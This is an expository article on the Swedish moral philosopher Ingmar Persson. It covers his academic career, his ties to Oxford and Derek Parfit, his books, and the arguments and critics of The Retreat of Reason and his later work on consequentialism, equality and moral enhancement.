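# Ingmar Persson: His Career, His Books and His Work on Moral Enhancement

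## Who is Ingmar Persson, and how has his career unfolded?

Ingmar Persson (born 1951) is a Swedish moral philosopher. He is emeritus professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg and a Distinguished Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics at the University of Oxford. He has written on perception, action, personal identity, free will, equality and the ethics of creating new people. He and the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed that human beings need to become morally better, if necessary by biomedical means, because their technology has outgrown their moral psychology. This proposal has drawn more replies than any other part of his work.

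### Route into philosophy

In *Han som skrev Out of the World* ("He Who Wrote *Out of the World*"), a Swedish essay about one of his own books, Persson (2022) describes how he came to philosophy. He writes of himself in the third person as "Hansom", a contraction of the Swedish for "he who". He warns readers not to equate Hansom with Ingmar Persson, because Hansom is only the part of himself that he can know through reflection, and Persson thinks people remain largely unknown to themselves. He is also looking back about fifty years. The account is therefore his reconstruction of his own motives, and others can check little of it.

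Persson writes that a teenage preoccupation with death led him to philosophy. Chores, work, family and hobbies occupy people from day to day, and they seldom look at their lives as a whole. Compared with the age and size of the universe, a life is a very brief episode, and it can end at any moment. Persson found this thought in the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), who held that the knowledge of death is the main impulse to philosophical reflection.

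He found it in fiction too, in the early work of the French novelist J. M. G. Le Clézio. Persson was born in 1951, according to the IxTheo library record *Persson, Ingmar 1951-*, and spent most of his teens in the 1960s, when Le Clézio's first books were coming out. In *Syndafloden* ("The Flood"), the novel Persson singles out, François Besson sees a girl die in a traffic accident and can no longer stop thinking about the threat of death. Besson burns his papers, wanders as a beggar and finally blinds himself by staring into the sun. Persson connects his attraction to such characters with his own ascetic temperament.

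Persson remained interested in Schopenhauer but did not treat him as an authority. Following Kant, Schopenhauer took space, time and causality to be forms that the mind imposes on experience. He thought people could get past these forms only through their own body, where they encounter the world as it is in itself, a single "will to life". Persson agrees that the body is special, because it is the only material thing we feel from the inside, as solid, while we perceive other things only by their surfaces. But we feel the body as having a shape, which is spatial, and as moving, which takes time, so this experience doesn't take us beyond space and time. Pleasure and pain do bear on the will, but it doesn't follow that the world consists of will.

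Persson says that his aim from the start was to reach philosophical conclusions that could guide how he should live. This aim isn't obvious in his earliest books.

### Lund

Persson took his doctorate in practical philosophy in 1981. According to the author note to one of his later books, which the bookseller BiggerBooks reproduces, he then worked at Lund University as a junior research fellow, lecturer and professor, and left for Gothenburg in 2004.

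The book from Persson's doctorate was *Reasons and Reason-Governed Actions* (1981), a work in the theory of action, the branch of philosophy that studies what it is to do something for a reason. He then published *The Primacy of Perception: Towards a Neutral Monism* (1985). Neutral monism is the view that mind and matter are both forms of one basic kind of thing, which is in itself neither mental nor physical. Neither book is about ethics in any ordinary sense.

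The papers from Persson's Lund years listed in Philosophie.ch's bibliography, *Ingmar Persson*, are similarly varied in topic. In 1993 he published a critical study of *Material Beings*, Peter van Inwagen's book on which material objects exist. In 1997 he argued that David Hume was not a "Humean" about motivation, and in 2000 he wrote on John Stuart Mill's attempt to derive the desirability of pleasure. A 2004 paper is subtitled "Why We are not Identical to Things of Any Kind". By then he had worked for two decades on what people are, what moves them to act and how the world appears to them, and he drew on much of this work in *The Retreat of Reason* a year later.

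Persson later returned to the subjects of his first two books, each time after thirty-eight years. He took up the subject of his doctorate again in *Reasons in Action* (2019) and that of his second book in *The Primacy of Perception Revisited* (2023).

### The Gothenburg chair

Swedish universities divide philosophy into theoretical philosophy, which covers logic, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge, and practical philosophy, which covers ethics, value theory, political philosophy and the theory of action. A "chair" (*lärostol*) is the established senior professorship in such a subject, and its holder may have the title *lärostolsprofessor*. Folke Tersman, for example, has this title in practical philosophy, according to Uppsala University's *Folke Tersman* page.

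Wlodek Rabinowicz took the chair in practical philosophy at Lund in 1995, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Wlodek Rabinowicz*. A department can have professors besides the one who holds the chair, which is probably why Persson's author note calls him "professor" at Lund but says that he moved to Gothenburg to take up "the chair".

Persson became emeritus some time between 2013 and 2019. He is still a professor in the author note to his *From Morality to the End of Reason* (2013) and emeritus in the 2019 note.

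The University of Gothenburg's *Ingmar Persson* page still has a description of his research that Persson wrote around 2010. It names two main projects, both in terms that need explaining.

The first was a book on the need to revise common-sense morality in a consequentialist direction. *Common-sense morality* means the moral rules and feelings most people hold before they do any philosophy. One of these rules is that harming someone is worse than failing to help. *Consequentialism* is the view that an act's rightness depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. For example, two people each want a man dead. One pushes him into a river, and the other watches him fall in and doesn't throw a rope, though it would be easy. Most people think the first has done something worse. But if the outcomes and the available alternatives were equally good or bad in both cases,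 a consequentialist must say they acted equally wrongly.

Persson saw a difficulty with carrying out the revision. He thinks there are no "external" practical reasons, meaning reasons that apply to people whatever they want. A philosopher who asks people to drop a familiar moral rule therefore can't give them such a reason to do so, and the revised morality may lose its authority over them.

The second project was with Savulescu. They started from the view that evolution fitted human moral psychology to small societies with simple technology, whereas people now live among millions and can affect conditions all over the world and far into the future. This led them to argue for *moral enhancement*, which means improving people's moral motivation, whether by education or by other means. Moral enhancement through drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical interventions is usually called *moral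 bioenhancement*. Both differ from *cognitive enhancement*, which improves abilities such as memory or intelligence but leaves open what people will use them for.

### The Oxford fellowship

Persson's second affiliation is with Oxford, where Savulescu worked. In 2002 the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese nonprofit, endowed a chair in practical ethics at the university. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics followed in 2003, within the Faculty of Philosophy, according to its *About Us* page. Savulescu held the chair from 2002 and founded the Centre, according to Munk Debates' *Julian Savulescu*. Practical ethics here means applying philosophical argument to questions such as genetic engineering, poverty or climate change. The Centre had no common doctrine and described its vision as "Socratic, not missionary".

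On 1 October 2024 the Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the Centre, with the philosopher Roger Crisp as founding director. It is part of Oxford's Humanities Division and has a wider brief, including public engagement and advice to groups that face ethical problems (University of Oxford, *Oxford University launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues*, 2024).

Persson was a research fellow at the Centre and never held the Uehiro Chair. Oxford gives no starting year, but the fellowship began before 2012. A short biography, CSB's *Ingmar Persson*, calls him a Distinguished Research Fellow and lists his 2012 book with Savulescu as forthcoming. He kept the title when the Centre became the Uehiro Oxford Institute, which still listed him as a fellow in January 2026.

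Some short biographies of Persson contain errors. IFDT, a philosophy institute in Belgrade, wrongly calls him a professor at Oxford. Carnegie Council's *Ingmar Persson* credits *The Retreat of Reason* to both him and Savulescu, but Persson wrote it alone.

### Derek Parfit

Oxford was also the home of Derek Parfit (1942–2017), whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) reshaped debates on personal identity and what we owe to people who don't yet exist. Parfit did not help found the Uehiro Centre. But *The Man from All Souls* (Lofthouse, 2023) reports that his biographer, David Edmonds, considers the Centre the natural outcome of a seminar Parfit had run with two colleagues three decades before.

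Persson and Parfit worked on many of the same problems and discussed at least one of them in public. Oxford Podcasts' *Ingmar Persson* has a lecture, posted in March 2011, on "Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion", with Parfit as the discussant. Some egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself. This implies that bringing the better-off down to the level of the worse-off would make the world better in one respect, even if no one gained. Parfit made this "levelling down" objection famous. He contrasted such egalitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, which seems to escape the objection. Persson, who had defended what he called "extreme egalitarianism", had already argued in a 2008 paper that levelling down could be worse for prioritarianism than for egalitarianism. So in the lecture he was questioning one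 of the main attractions of a view that Parfit had made prominent.

They also disagreed, more deeply, about reasons. Parfit spent much of his later life defending objective moral truths and irreducible reasons that hold independently of anyone's desires. In an Oxford talk posted in 2013, Persson argued that desiring pleasure for its own sake makes it certain that pleasure is desirable for you. He said the desire could not make this certain if pleasure's desirability rested on the kind of non-natural, irreducible reason Parfit believed in.

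After Parfit's death, Persson published two pieces in 2021 on how Parfit's thinking changed between *Reasons and Persons* and *On What Matters*. One is subtitled "From Revisionism to Conciliationalism". He then contributed a chapter called "Derek, to My Mind" to *Derek Parfit: His Life and Thought* (2025), which is part intellectual biography and part memoir. Its contributors include Parfit's widow, his sister and many of his closest friends, according to the publisher's description in Readings' *Derek Parfit* (2025). Persson's inclusion suggests that his tie to Parfit was personal as well as professional.

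### The main books

Persson has published most of his books with Oxford University Press, nearly all of them after the move to Gothenburg:

- *Reasons and Reason-Governed Actions* (1981): the book of the doctorate, on acting for reasons.
- *The Primacy of Perception* (1985): a case for neutral monism.
- *Jämlikhet från början* (2004, "Equality from the Beginning"): a Swedish book on human worth in genetics and biotechnology.
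- *The Retreat of Reason* (2005): on what attitudes it is rational to take to time, personal identity, free will and responsibility. Around 2010 Persson called it his main publication.
- *Unfit for the Future* (2012, with Savulescu): the book-length case for moral enhancement.
- *From Morality to the End of Reason* (2013): on rights, reasons and responsibility, and the outcome of the first Gothenburg project.
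- *Inclusive Ethics* (2017): an attempt to widen the reach of beneficence, or doing good to others, and of justice understood as equality.
- *Reasons in Action* (2019): a theory of intentional action.
- *Morality from Compassion* (2021): on compassion as a basis for morality, a theme he shares with Schopenhauer.
- *Out of the World* (2021): on how his own personality has shaped his philosophical views.

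Unlike Persson's other late books, *Reasons in Action* is not about ethics. In it, he tries to explain intentional action without using any concept specific to the theory of action, so that the explanation does not assume what it is meant to explain. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that he had given an account of what intentional actions consist of rather than a reduction of the concept, but still called the book a genuine contribution.

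Persson also edited the second edition of *The Blackwell Guide to Ethical Theory* (2013) with the American philosopher Hugh LaFollette. He has kept publishing as an emeritus, in Swedish as much as in English. His papers since 2024 include one with Savulescu on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and a Swedish one in which he proposes a compromise on whether free will is compatible with determinism. He had two pieces in *What is the Point of Moral Philosophy?* in 2026. In one he replies to critics, and in the other he asks whether modern moral philosophy is "Inconclusive and Esoteric to the Point of Pointlessness".

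## What does The Retreat of Reason argue?

In *The Retreat of Reason* (2005), Persson asks how people should live if some of the attitudes that make their lives enjoyable are irrational. He distinguishes the rationalist, who wants above all to live by philosophical truth and so to have only attitudes that stand up to it, from the satisfactionalist, who wants the most fulfilling life, measured in pleasure and felt satisfaction. Persson argues that in practice nobody can achieve both aims. People care more about some times than about others, care more about themselves than about other people, and believe that people deserve good or bad treatment for what they do. He thinks that none of these attitudes has a rational justification, and that life would be much less fulfilling without them.

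A satisfactionalist need not be selfish and may have the preferences Persson calls "ideals". Jonas Olson, in a review of *The Retreat of Reason*, gives the example of someone who wants peace in the Middle East more than their own greatest satisfaction.

"Retreat" in the title has two meanings, one for each aim. It can mean a refuge, where rationalists live by reason alone, without everyday attitudes. It can also mean a withdrawal, since satisfactionalists stop letting reason determine how they live.

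Ancient Greek philosophers typically thought that the rational life would also be the happiest. Persson shares their belief that philosophy should guide how people live, but he expects the result to make them less happy. He returns to this contrast in *Dubbeltänkande mellan filosofiska reflektioner och vardagsreaktioner* (2024) ("Double Thinking between Philosophical Reflections and Everyday Reactions"), where he cites Epicurus's view that philosophy brings about a happy life through argument and discussion. *The Retreat of Reason* (2005) also argues that living rationally conflicts with the moral aim of giving everyone as much fulfilment as possible and distributing it justly.

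According to the publisher's description, which Powell's reproduces, Persson holds that neither aim is less rational than the other. He doesn't conclude that people ought to choose reason. If what you want most is a fulfilling life, and an irrational attitude helps you to have one, it is rational to keep that attitude.

Olson compared the book in scope and ambition to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* and Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*, and thought it was as sophisticated and rigorous as they are.

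### Pleasure, value and reasons

Persson lays the groundwork in the first two of the book's five parts, beginning with pleasure and pain. In his view, painfulness is a felt quality of a sensation that depends on the sensation's other qualities. A toothache, for instance, hurts because of how its throbbing feels, and we dislike it because it hurts.

He then rejects psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain, holding that they want other things for their own sake too. Oscar Horta (2008), in a review of *The Retreat of Reason*, agrees but doubts that Persson has proved it. If someone gives up a pleasure to help a stranger, a hedonist can always reply that the person wanted the satisfaction of deciding to help, or to escape the distress of refusing.

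Persson's account of value starts from the difference between beliefs, which should fit the world, and desires, which aim to make the world fit them. He concludes that value always depends on someone's attitudes. Horta objects that this may explain where reasons for action come from, but not what is good for a person. People sometimes choose what they know to be bad for themselves to benefit others or live up to an ideal.

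In 2024 Persson still found it plausible that pain is bad for us simply because we dislike it for its own sake. But he admitted he was much less confident about moral goodness, which is supposed to have value for everyone, whatever they want.

He also separates three things that philosophers call reasons. Suppose you take an umbrella because it is raining. The truth that it is raining is a *real* reason. What you believe to be a reason is an *apparent* reason, and it may be false. The *explanatory* reason is the fact that you have certain beliefs and desires, and only this causes you to act. Olson thinks the distinction settles the old dispute about whether reasons are causes, because the answer depends on which kind of reason you mean.

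Persson's argument against external reasons is the most contested part of the groundwork. He defends internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons ultimately depend on that person's desires. Suppose you think that your reasons for apologising to a friend outweigh all the reasons against it. An internalist says you can't still ask "Why shall I apologise?" and mean that you're undecided, because your reasons already involve what moves you. On externalism, you could accept the reasons and remain unmoved. You would then be asking for something else to move you, and Persson can't see what that could be.

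Olson replies that this argument confuses whether reasons depend on desires with whether accepting a reason necessarily motivates. An externalist about reasons can say that your reason to apologise doesn't depend on your desires, and also that anyone who sincerely accepts a decisive reason will feel some motivation to act on it. For this externalist, "Why shall I apologise?" makes as little sense as it does for Persson, so the argument doesn't support internalism about reasons. Horta found Persson's defence of internalism fairly convincing overall, but he too noted that Persson doesn't clearly separate the two questions.

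Persson kept the view that reasons depend on desires. Olson (2022), in a review of *Out of the World*, reports an exchange with Parfit, who wondered why we couldn't have reasons to want more happy years that don't depend on our desires. Persson asks why we would need such reasons, given that we want those years anyway. This is a fair challenge to externalism, but it doesn't repair the argument that Olson criticised. Olson also objects that moral demands may have no authority over people who don't want to be moral, a difficulty Persson had himself seen around 2010.

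The dilemma can survive without internalism. As Persson points out, people who believe in objective values will probably count both rationality and fulfilment among them. Horta explains that Persson still assumes internalism because it is the harder case for him. Conflict is easy to find if objective reasons can oppose our desires. But Persson's claim that neither aim is less rational does seem to need internalism, or something like it, because objective reasons, if they exist, might favour one of the two lives.

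### Time

Most people care more about the near future than the distant future, and more about the future than the past. Persson thinks both biases are irrational.

Suppose you can hear either one hour of music you love tonight or three hours of it a month from now. The concerts are equally likely to happen, and you would enjoy each hour equally. The later concert therefore offers three times as much pleasure, yet many people would choose tonight's.

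Persson explains this by how vividly we imagine things. What we perceive now is the most vivid. If you hold out for the later concert, you feel the discomfort of an unsatisfied desire now, and this makes the later pleasure fade from your mind. A rationalist should take that discomfort into account, but waiting is the better choice unless the discomfort is as bad as two hours of music are good. Persson writes that being cognitively rational "requires representing all relevant information equally vividly". The same mechanism applies to pain. In *Förnuftet – en fördärvlig fördel?* (2026) ("Reason: A Ruinous Advantage?"), he says that people will usually accept a much worse pain next month to escape a milder one tomorrow.

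The bias towards the future is harder to give up, because most people see nothing wrong with it. We would rather have a painful operation behind us than an equally painful one ahead of us. According to Horta, our attempts to explain why are circular, because we say the future matters more since we are going to live through it, which only repeats that it is the future. Horta thought this part of the book was very hard to answer.

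*I tid och otid* ("In Season and Out of Season", 2025) is Persson's most recent full article on time. In modern physics, past, present and future all exist in a four-dimensional spacetime, and nothing in it corresponds to our experience of time passing. Persson rejects Parfit's claim that if time's passage is an illusion, it can't be irrational to be neutral between times. Colours may exist only in our experience, but it isn't irrational to surround yourself with colours you like, and it would be irrational to become indifferent to them merely because they are subjective. So the irrationality of the biases must have another source. He finds it incomprehensible that *before* and *after* could matter in themselves, any more than *left* and *right* do.

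This is closer to a challenge than a proof, since someone who thinks time is special will reject the comparison with left and right. More recently, Abelard Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, also finds it surprisingly difficult to justify our ordinary ways of caring about time. Many philosophers condemn the near bias and accept the future bias, partly because they assume the two have different explanations. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* disputes that assumption, and Persson's account also conflicts with it, because he traces both biases to vividness.

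Rationalists should try to get rid of both biases. They will then have to look at their lives from the point of view of eternity, from which writing a book, or almost any other project, seems futile. Satisfactionalists should keep the biases, because the biases help keep us alert to what is coming and removing them would take more effort than it is worth.

### The self

Persson claims that we are not identical to things of any kind, a view of personal identity he calls "factual nihilism". We still exist on this view, because the word "I" refers to a subject who has experiences. But this subject doesn't belong to any kind of thing, bodily or mental, that has its own conditions for remaining the same thing over time.

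In his 2022 essay, Persson briefly sets out one of his arguments, which uses two beliefs that most people share. The first is that we could go on existing after losing consciousness for good, as long as our heart and lungs kept working. People say things like "I want to be put to death if I become permanently unconscious", which assumes that they would still exist. The second is that you would have a new body if surgeons moved the parts of your brain that sustain your consciousness into another body, and someone woke up there with your memories and personality.

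Now suppose that your old body stays alive, permanently unconscious. The first belief implies that you are the patient left behind, and the second implies that you are the person who woke up. You can't be both, since they are different individuals. Persson concludes that our concept of our own identity contains conflicting elements, so it is irrational to care whether some future person is identical with you.

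Horta finds this less convincing than the argument about time. He argues that we are more certain that some account of our survival is true than we are of either belief, so we should give up one of the two beliefs. The transplant leaves too many candidates for being you, and it doesn't help to conclude that you are none of them. Horta suggests the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that we are embodied minds: we exist as long as our mind does, and the mind needs some continuing physical basis. On this view you go where your consciousness goes, and the unconscious patient isn't you. The drawback is that we didn't exist before we became conscious in the womb.

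In 2024 Persson discussed a position of this sort, without naming McMahan or Horta. He grants that some part of your brain might have to survive for you to survive. But he argues that surgeons could replace that part bit by bit, always choosing bits that are inactive at the time, until nothing of the original remained.

He also describes a case in which the mind shrinks almost to nothing. You are in constant pain while a surgeon removes your memories and character traits one by one, and you are too absorbed by the pain to notice. You still seem to be the one feeling it. Then the surgeon moves the parts of the brain responsible for the pain into a body quite unlike yours. Few people would say that you feel the pain in that body, because nothing characteristic of you is left. Persson concludes that either the bodily or the mental side of our identity can shrink to a minimum, but that if both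 do, what remains is not enough to make someone you.

Persson again uses vividness to explain why people care so much about themselves. We imagine our own future pain from the inside, as a continuation of what we feel now, but we imagine another person's pain from the outside, starting from their screams and grimaces.

Persson argues that rationalists should give their own interests no special weight, but that satisfactionalists should go on favouring themselves because they would lose too much by stopping. Horta points out that the case for impartiality doesn't depend on this argument, since harms and benefits may matter equally whoever experiences them, even if every self is real. He adds, as Parfit had argued, that what we care about in our own survival may be the continuation of certain mental states rather than identity.

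### Responsibility and desert

The last part of the book is about *desert*, the idea that people merit good or bad treatment because of what they have done or what they are like. Persson argues that desert requires ultimate responsibility, and that nobody has it.

Someone who returns a lost wallet is responsible for this because of some feature she has, such as having done it intentionally. To be *ultimately* responsible, she must also be responsible for whatever caused her to have that feature, perhaps her honesty. For this she needs a further feature, and she must be responsible for its causes too. The series can't go on forever, because she hasn't existed forever. It leads back to her upbringing and finally to the egg and sperm she came from, and she had no control over those. Olson notes that Henry Sidgwick, Nagel and Galen Strawson gave similar arguments.

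In *En kompromiss mellan kompatibilism och inkompatibilism* (2025) ("A Compromise between Compatibilism and Incompatibilism"), Persson adds that if the universe isn't deterministic, some of a person's intentions may arise at random, but she doesn't control random events either. He also explains why desert requires so much. To say that someone deserves a reward is to say that it would be just, because its value to them matches the value of what they did. This match is just only if the value of the act comes entirely from the agent, which Persson thinks is never the case.

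Persson keeps a more modest kind, which he calls direct responsibility. You have it when you act on an intention that you formed by weighing reasons, free from compulsion. A kleptomaniac who steals lacks it, and so does someone who hands over money at gunpoint. Direct responsibility is forward-looking, in that it allows praise, blame and punishment to influence what people will do, and it is compatible with determinism. The compromise in the title is to accept both that determinism rules out desert, as incompatibilists rightly hold, and that it leaves another kind of responsibility intact, as compatibilists do.

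Persson argues that rationalists should therefore give up the idea of desert and much of their emotional life with it. Anger includes the thought that someone deserves to suffer for what they did, and gratitude, pride, shame, admiration and guilt contain similar thoughts. Satisfactionalists should keep these feelings. He thinks evolution has rooted them so deeply that hardly anyone could remove them.

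Much of the 2025 article replies to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies in *Determined* (2023) that anyone is morally responsible in any sense, yet says we have a moral duty to stop thinking in terms of desert. Persson finds this inconsistent, because if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it, and on Sapolsky's view nobody can do anything except what they actually do. There is then no point in talking about what people ought to do. Persson's own position avoids the problem only if "able" means something like "free from compulsion", since in a deterministic world nobody could have acted differently given the whole of the past.

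Persson and Sapolsky also disagree about prisons. Sapolsky compares imprisonment to quarantine, which should restrict people only as far as the safety of others requires. He thinks society should also compensate prisoners for their lost freedom, and for the bad childhoods that led many of them to crime. Persson objects that prison might then become so pleasant that people would commit crimes to get in, so it has to be unpleasant enough to deter them. Because he understands justice as equality, he admits that this can be unjust to people whose lives have already been worse than most, but he thinks the gain in general safety outweighs the injustice.

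### From dilemma to double thinking

Horta doubts that the book's dilemma is between reason and satisfaction. If Persson is right about internalism, rationalists have a reason to follow reason only because they want to. So the conflict is between two desires, and both sides are satisfactionalists of a kind. This holds if satisfaction means getting what you want, but Persson's satisfactionalist seeks *felt* satisfaction, and a rationalist could get what they wanted and still be miserable.

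Persson's article on double thinking does describe a conflict within one person, himself. Like the Stoics, who condensed their philosophy into maxims they could repeat every day, he condenses his into seven theses. Three of them correspond to the main arguments of the 2005 book: you occupy a vanishingly small part of space and time, you deserve nothing, and your identity over time is not worth caring about in itself. Another, that the physical world is not as it appears to the senses, develops the book's appendix, where Persson argued that we can never really touch the people we love because we perceive only our own sense impressions of them. Horta thought this the least pressing of the book's conflicts, since we could simply reinterpret what we mean by physical contact. The remaining theses are that most of your life is beyond your control, that it was extremely unlikely that you would ever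 exist, and that you can't justify your beliefs about anything beyond your present experience.

Persson now says that trying to live by these theses would end in a mental breakdown, which changes the dilemma. In 2005, his rationalists could at least try to reform themselves, even if it took great sacrifice, but in 2024 he regards their goal as psychologically impossible. He compares it to a statue that you carve as a model of how you would like to look. Even if you find that you can never look like that, the statue can still have value as a picture of your ideal. He can neither live by his philosophy nor forget it, so he lives an ordinary life with recurring attacks of what he calls philosophical vertigo. He could let everyday routine lull him completely, but he would be ashamed to accept living a lie, even one that no human being can escape.

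## What do his later books say about morality and the point of philosophy?

In *The Retreat of Reason*, Persson mainly asked how philosophical truth would affect a person's own life. His later books are more about what people owe to others. He concludes that common-sense morality has no good defence, and that his proposed replacement is hard to apply and unlikely to persuade many people. By 2021 he was also asking whether there is any point in doing philosophy.

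### Killing and letting die

Persson spends much of *From Morality to the End of Reason* (2013) attacking the *act-omission doctrine*, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than letting the same harm happen. He thinks this doctrine captures the core of common-sense morality. In a review of the book, Olof Leffler (2016) explains that Persson traces the doctrine to two more basic ideas, one about rights and one about causes.

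Suppose Anna wants a man dead and poisons his coffee. Bea wants another man dead, finds him just after he has swallowed poison by accident, and withholds the antidote she has in her bag. Both men die, and most people think Anna acted worse.

The idea about rights is that people have negative rights to life, limb and property, which forbid others to interfere, but no positive rights to other people's help. Anna violated her victim's right to life, but Bea violated no right, because her victim had no right to her antidote. The idea about causes is that people are responsible for an event in proportion to how much they cause it. Anna caused a death, whereas Bea, on the usual view, only failed to prevent one.

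Persson rejects both ideas. Bea's excuse depends on her owning the antidote. A theory of property rights has to explain how much people could take from nature when nobody yet owned anything, and Persson doesn't believe any theory can. He also replaces the causal idea of responsibility with the view that we are responsible for the outcome of our practical deliberation. Anna and Bea each considered what to do and settled on a man's death, so on this view they seem equally responsible.

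Leffler thinks Persson's criticism of negative rights and his paradoxes for the act-omission doctrine are strong challenges to anyone who defends the doctrine. One kind of paradox arises if Anna also has an antidote, so costly that a bystander could permissibly keep it. If Anna keeps it, she only lets the man die, which seems permissible. But she also lets herself kill him, and it is hard to see how that could be permissible if killing him is wrong.

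Persson admits that his arguments don't affect special rights, such as those that promises create, and that there might be pragmatic reasons to keep general rights. Leffler suggests that rights may belong primarily to political and legal systems, so that legislation could settle who owns what. But legislators would still need some basis for deciding, and a consequentialist will say they should decide by the outcomes.

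Persson is a consequentialist, but he rejects most consequentialists' assumption that "better than" is transitive, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If C were better than A, the three outcomes would form a circle and none would be best. His rule is therefore more complicated than "choose the best". Roughly, an outcome has to match (be at least as good as) only those rivals that match everything it matches. In the circle, A matches B but C doesn't, so C doesn't count against A. A therefore passes, and B and C pass by the same reasoning.

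### Why the revised morality lacks authority

Persson expects this kind of morality to lose its authority, partly because it is so demanding. If Bea's omission is as bad as a killing, then people in rich countries who could save lives cheaply but don't deserve a great deal of blame.

The other difficulty comes from his view that reasons depend on desires. He holds that people have reason to satisfy their desires for things they want for their own sake, as long as those desires don't rest on a mistake. Suppose Bea understands exactly what her victim will suffer and still doesn't care. Persson can say that she acts wrongly, but not that she has a reason to act otherwise. In *The Fundamental Problem of Philosophy* (2018), he attributes the authority of common-sense morality to the exposure effect, people's tendency to become attached to whatever they have often encountered. A new morality would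 lack this advantage.

Sven Nyholm (2014) reviewed the book for the journal *Utilitas*, and Leffler reviewed it in Swedish two years later. Leffler doubts that most people hold the doctrines Persson ascribes to them. Persson appeals to evolution and to the fact that harming people is easier than benefiting them, but he cites no empirical evidence, and people's views may be vaguer or depend more on the situation. Leffler also complains that Persson dismisses Kantian ethics in a paragraph and never mentions virtue ethics or contractualism, which bases morality on what people could agree to. So at most, Persson has shown that his consequentialism is better than some of its rivals.

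Leffler also objects to the account of reasons. A reason has to count in favor of something, and the absence of a mistake only removes one objection to acting on a desire, without explaining why anyone should act on it. Leffler concludes that Persson's theory is incomplete, and that a complete one might connect reasons more closely to morality. That is possible, but the suggestion doesn't yet show that Bea has a reason to hand over the antidote.

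### Possible people and other animals

In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), Persson starts from two ideas that he finds in everyday morality: we have a reason to benefit others, and justice requires an equal distribution of benefits. He argues that both have much wider implications than people realise.

In a review of *Inclusive Ethics*, Jonathan Lewis explains that Persson divides welfare into well-being, which consists of experiences such as enjoyment, and autonomy, which includes getting what you want even if you never know it. For example, a novelist who wants her last book to appear after her death can benefit when it does. For an animal without the capacity for autonomy, only well-being matters.

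On Persson's view, anything that could become conscious can benefit or suffer harm. An early foetus feels nothing, so nothing can be intrinsically bad for it, but death can still harm it by depriving it of good experiences it would have had. He concludes that abortion is harder to justify morally than many people believe. He still thinks it should be legal, because in his view the law should generally demand less than morality.

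He even holds that never existing can be worse for someone than existing with a good life. In *Persson's merely possible persons* (2020), Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell explain why this view might be attractive. Most people think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, which is easy to justify if existence can be worse for that person than non-existence. But then things would have to be better or worse for people in a world where they don't exist. Persson accepts this by treating them as merely possible beings. Bykvist and Campbell argue that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and he replied in 2021. He may not need the claim, because according to Lewis he also thinks that adding people with good lives can increase the value an outcome contains, whether or not anyone is better off than they would have been.

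If possible people count, a very large population whose lives are barely worth living might be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. One argument for it moves in many small steps, each to a larger and slightly worse-off population that seems better than the one before. Because Persson denies that "better than" is transitive, he can accept every step and still deny that the last population is better than the first.

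He gives non-human animals the same kind of consideration. He rejects the common claim that humans matter more because they are more intelligent, rational or moral. Humans also differ from one another in these respects, he replies, and some don't surpass all other animals in them. He considers species no better a reason than race for giving some individuals more weight. He admits that it could therefore be right to concentrate our resources on making life slightly better for countless invertebrates, a consequence most people will find absurd.

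### Equality when nobody deserves more

Persson calls his view of justice "extreme egalitarianism". He thinks everyone should be equally well off unless something makes an inequality just or some people autonomously choose to be worse off. In a review of *Inclusive Ethics*, David Kaspar reports that Persson defends this view by "demolition". People usually justify inequality by saying that the better-off deserve what they have or have a right to it. Persson had already rejected desert in *The Retreat of Reason*, and he rejects rights as well.

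Suppose Ann has 10 units of welfare and Bo has 4, only because Ann was luckier in her genes and upbringing. The table compares this with three alternatives.

| Outcome | Ann | Bo | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Transfer | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| Growth | 14 | 5 | 19 | 9 |
| Levelling down | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The transfer is an easy case, since it removes the injustice without reducing total welfare. Growth is harder, because it benefits both people but widens the gap between them. Persson says we can only balance beneficence against justice intuitively, and that there will often be no determinate answer.

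Levelling down harms Ann and doesn't benefit Bo, yet it makes the outcome more just. This is Parfit's levelling-down objection. In *Prioritarianism, Levelling Down and Welfare Diffusion*, Persson (2010) says he doesn't find it serious. He can accept that levelling down is better in one respect, because it removes an injustice. But his morality also includes beneficence, and six units of welfare have been lost, so he can still say the outcome is worse overall. This won't satisfy people who think nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone.

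Persson also argues that the levelling down objection applies just as much to prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for the worse off. Suppose they count each person's first four units in full and any further units at half. Ann's ten units are then worth 7 and Bo's four are worth 4, for a total of 11, or about 0.79 per unit. If Ann is levelled down to four units, the total falls to 8, but every unit counts in full, so the average rises to 1. Persson thinks this higher average makes the outcome better in one respect on the prioritarian view. In *Prioritarianism*, Michael Weber (2014) replies that prioritarians value the total and care no more about the average than about people's average height.

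Weber's reply seems right, but it doesn't answer Persson's objection about "welfare diffusion", which concerns the total. With the same weights, one person with 14 units scores 9, while 14 people with one unit each score 14. Even ten people with one unit each score 10, although there is less welfare in total and everyone's life is much poorer. Egalitarianism doesn't imply this, because a lone person or an equal group doesn't become more equal by being worse off. Prioritarians could restrict their view to populations of a fixed size, but Persson could hardly do the same, given how much importance he attaches to bringing people into existence.

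Kaspar finds the principle of equality easy to deny. He imagines two equally capable colleagues who each earn $15 an hour. Suzie works eight hours a day and enjoys her free time, while Jane chooses to work twelve. After five days Suzie has $600 and Jane has $900. Kaspar thinks this is just and that Persson must call it unjust. But Persson wants people to be equal in welfare, which includes the enjoyment Suzie gets from her free time, and he allows people to choose to be worse off. The principle is harder to accept when a less talented colleague works as long as Jane but earns less, since Persson would say this colleague should be just as well off as Jane. Lewis mentions another familiar problem for equality of welfare, which is that people who need champagne to be as happy as everyone else would have a claim to extra income.

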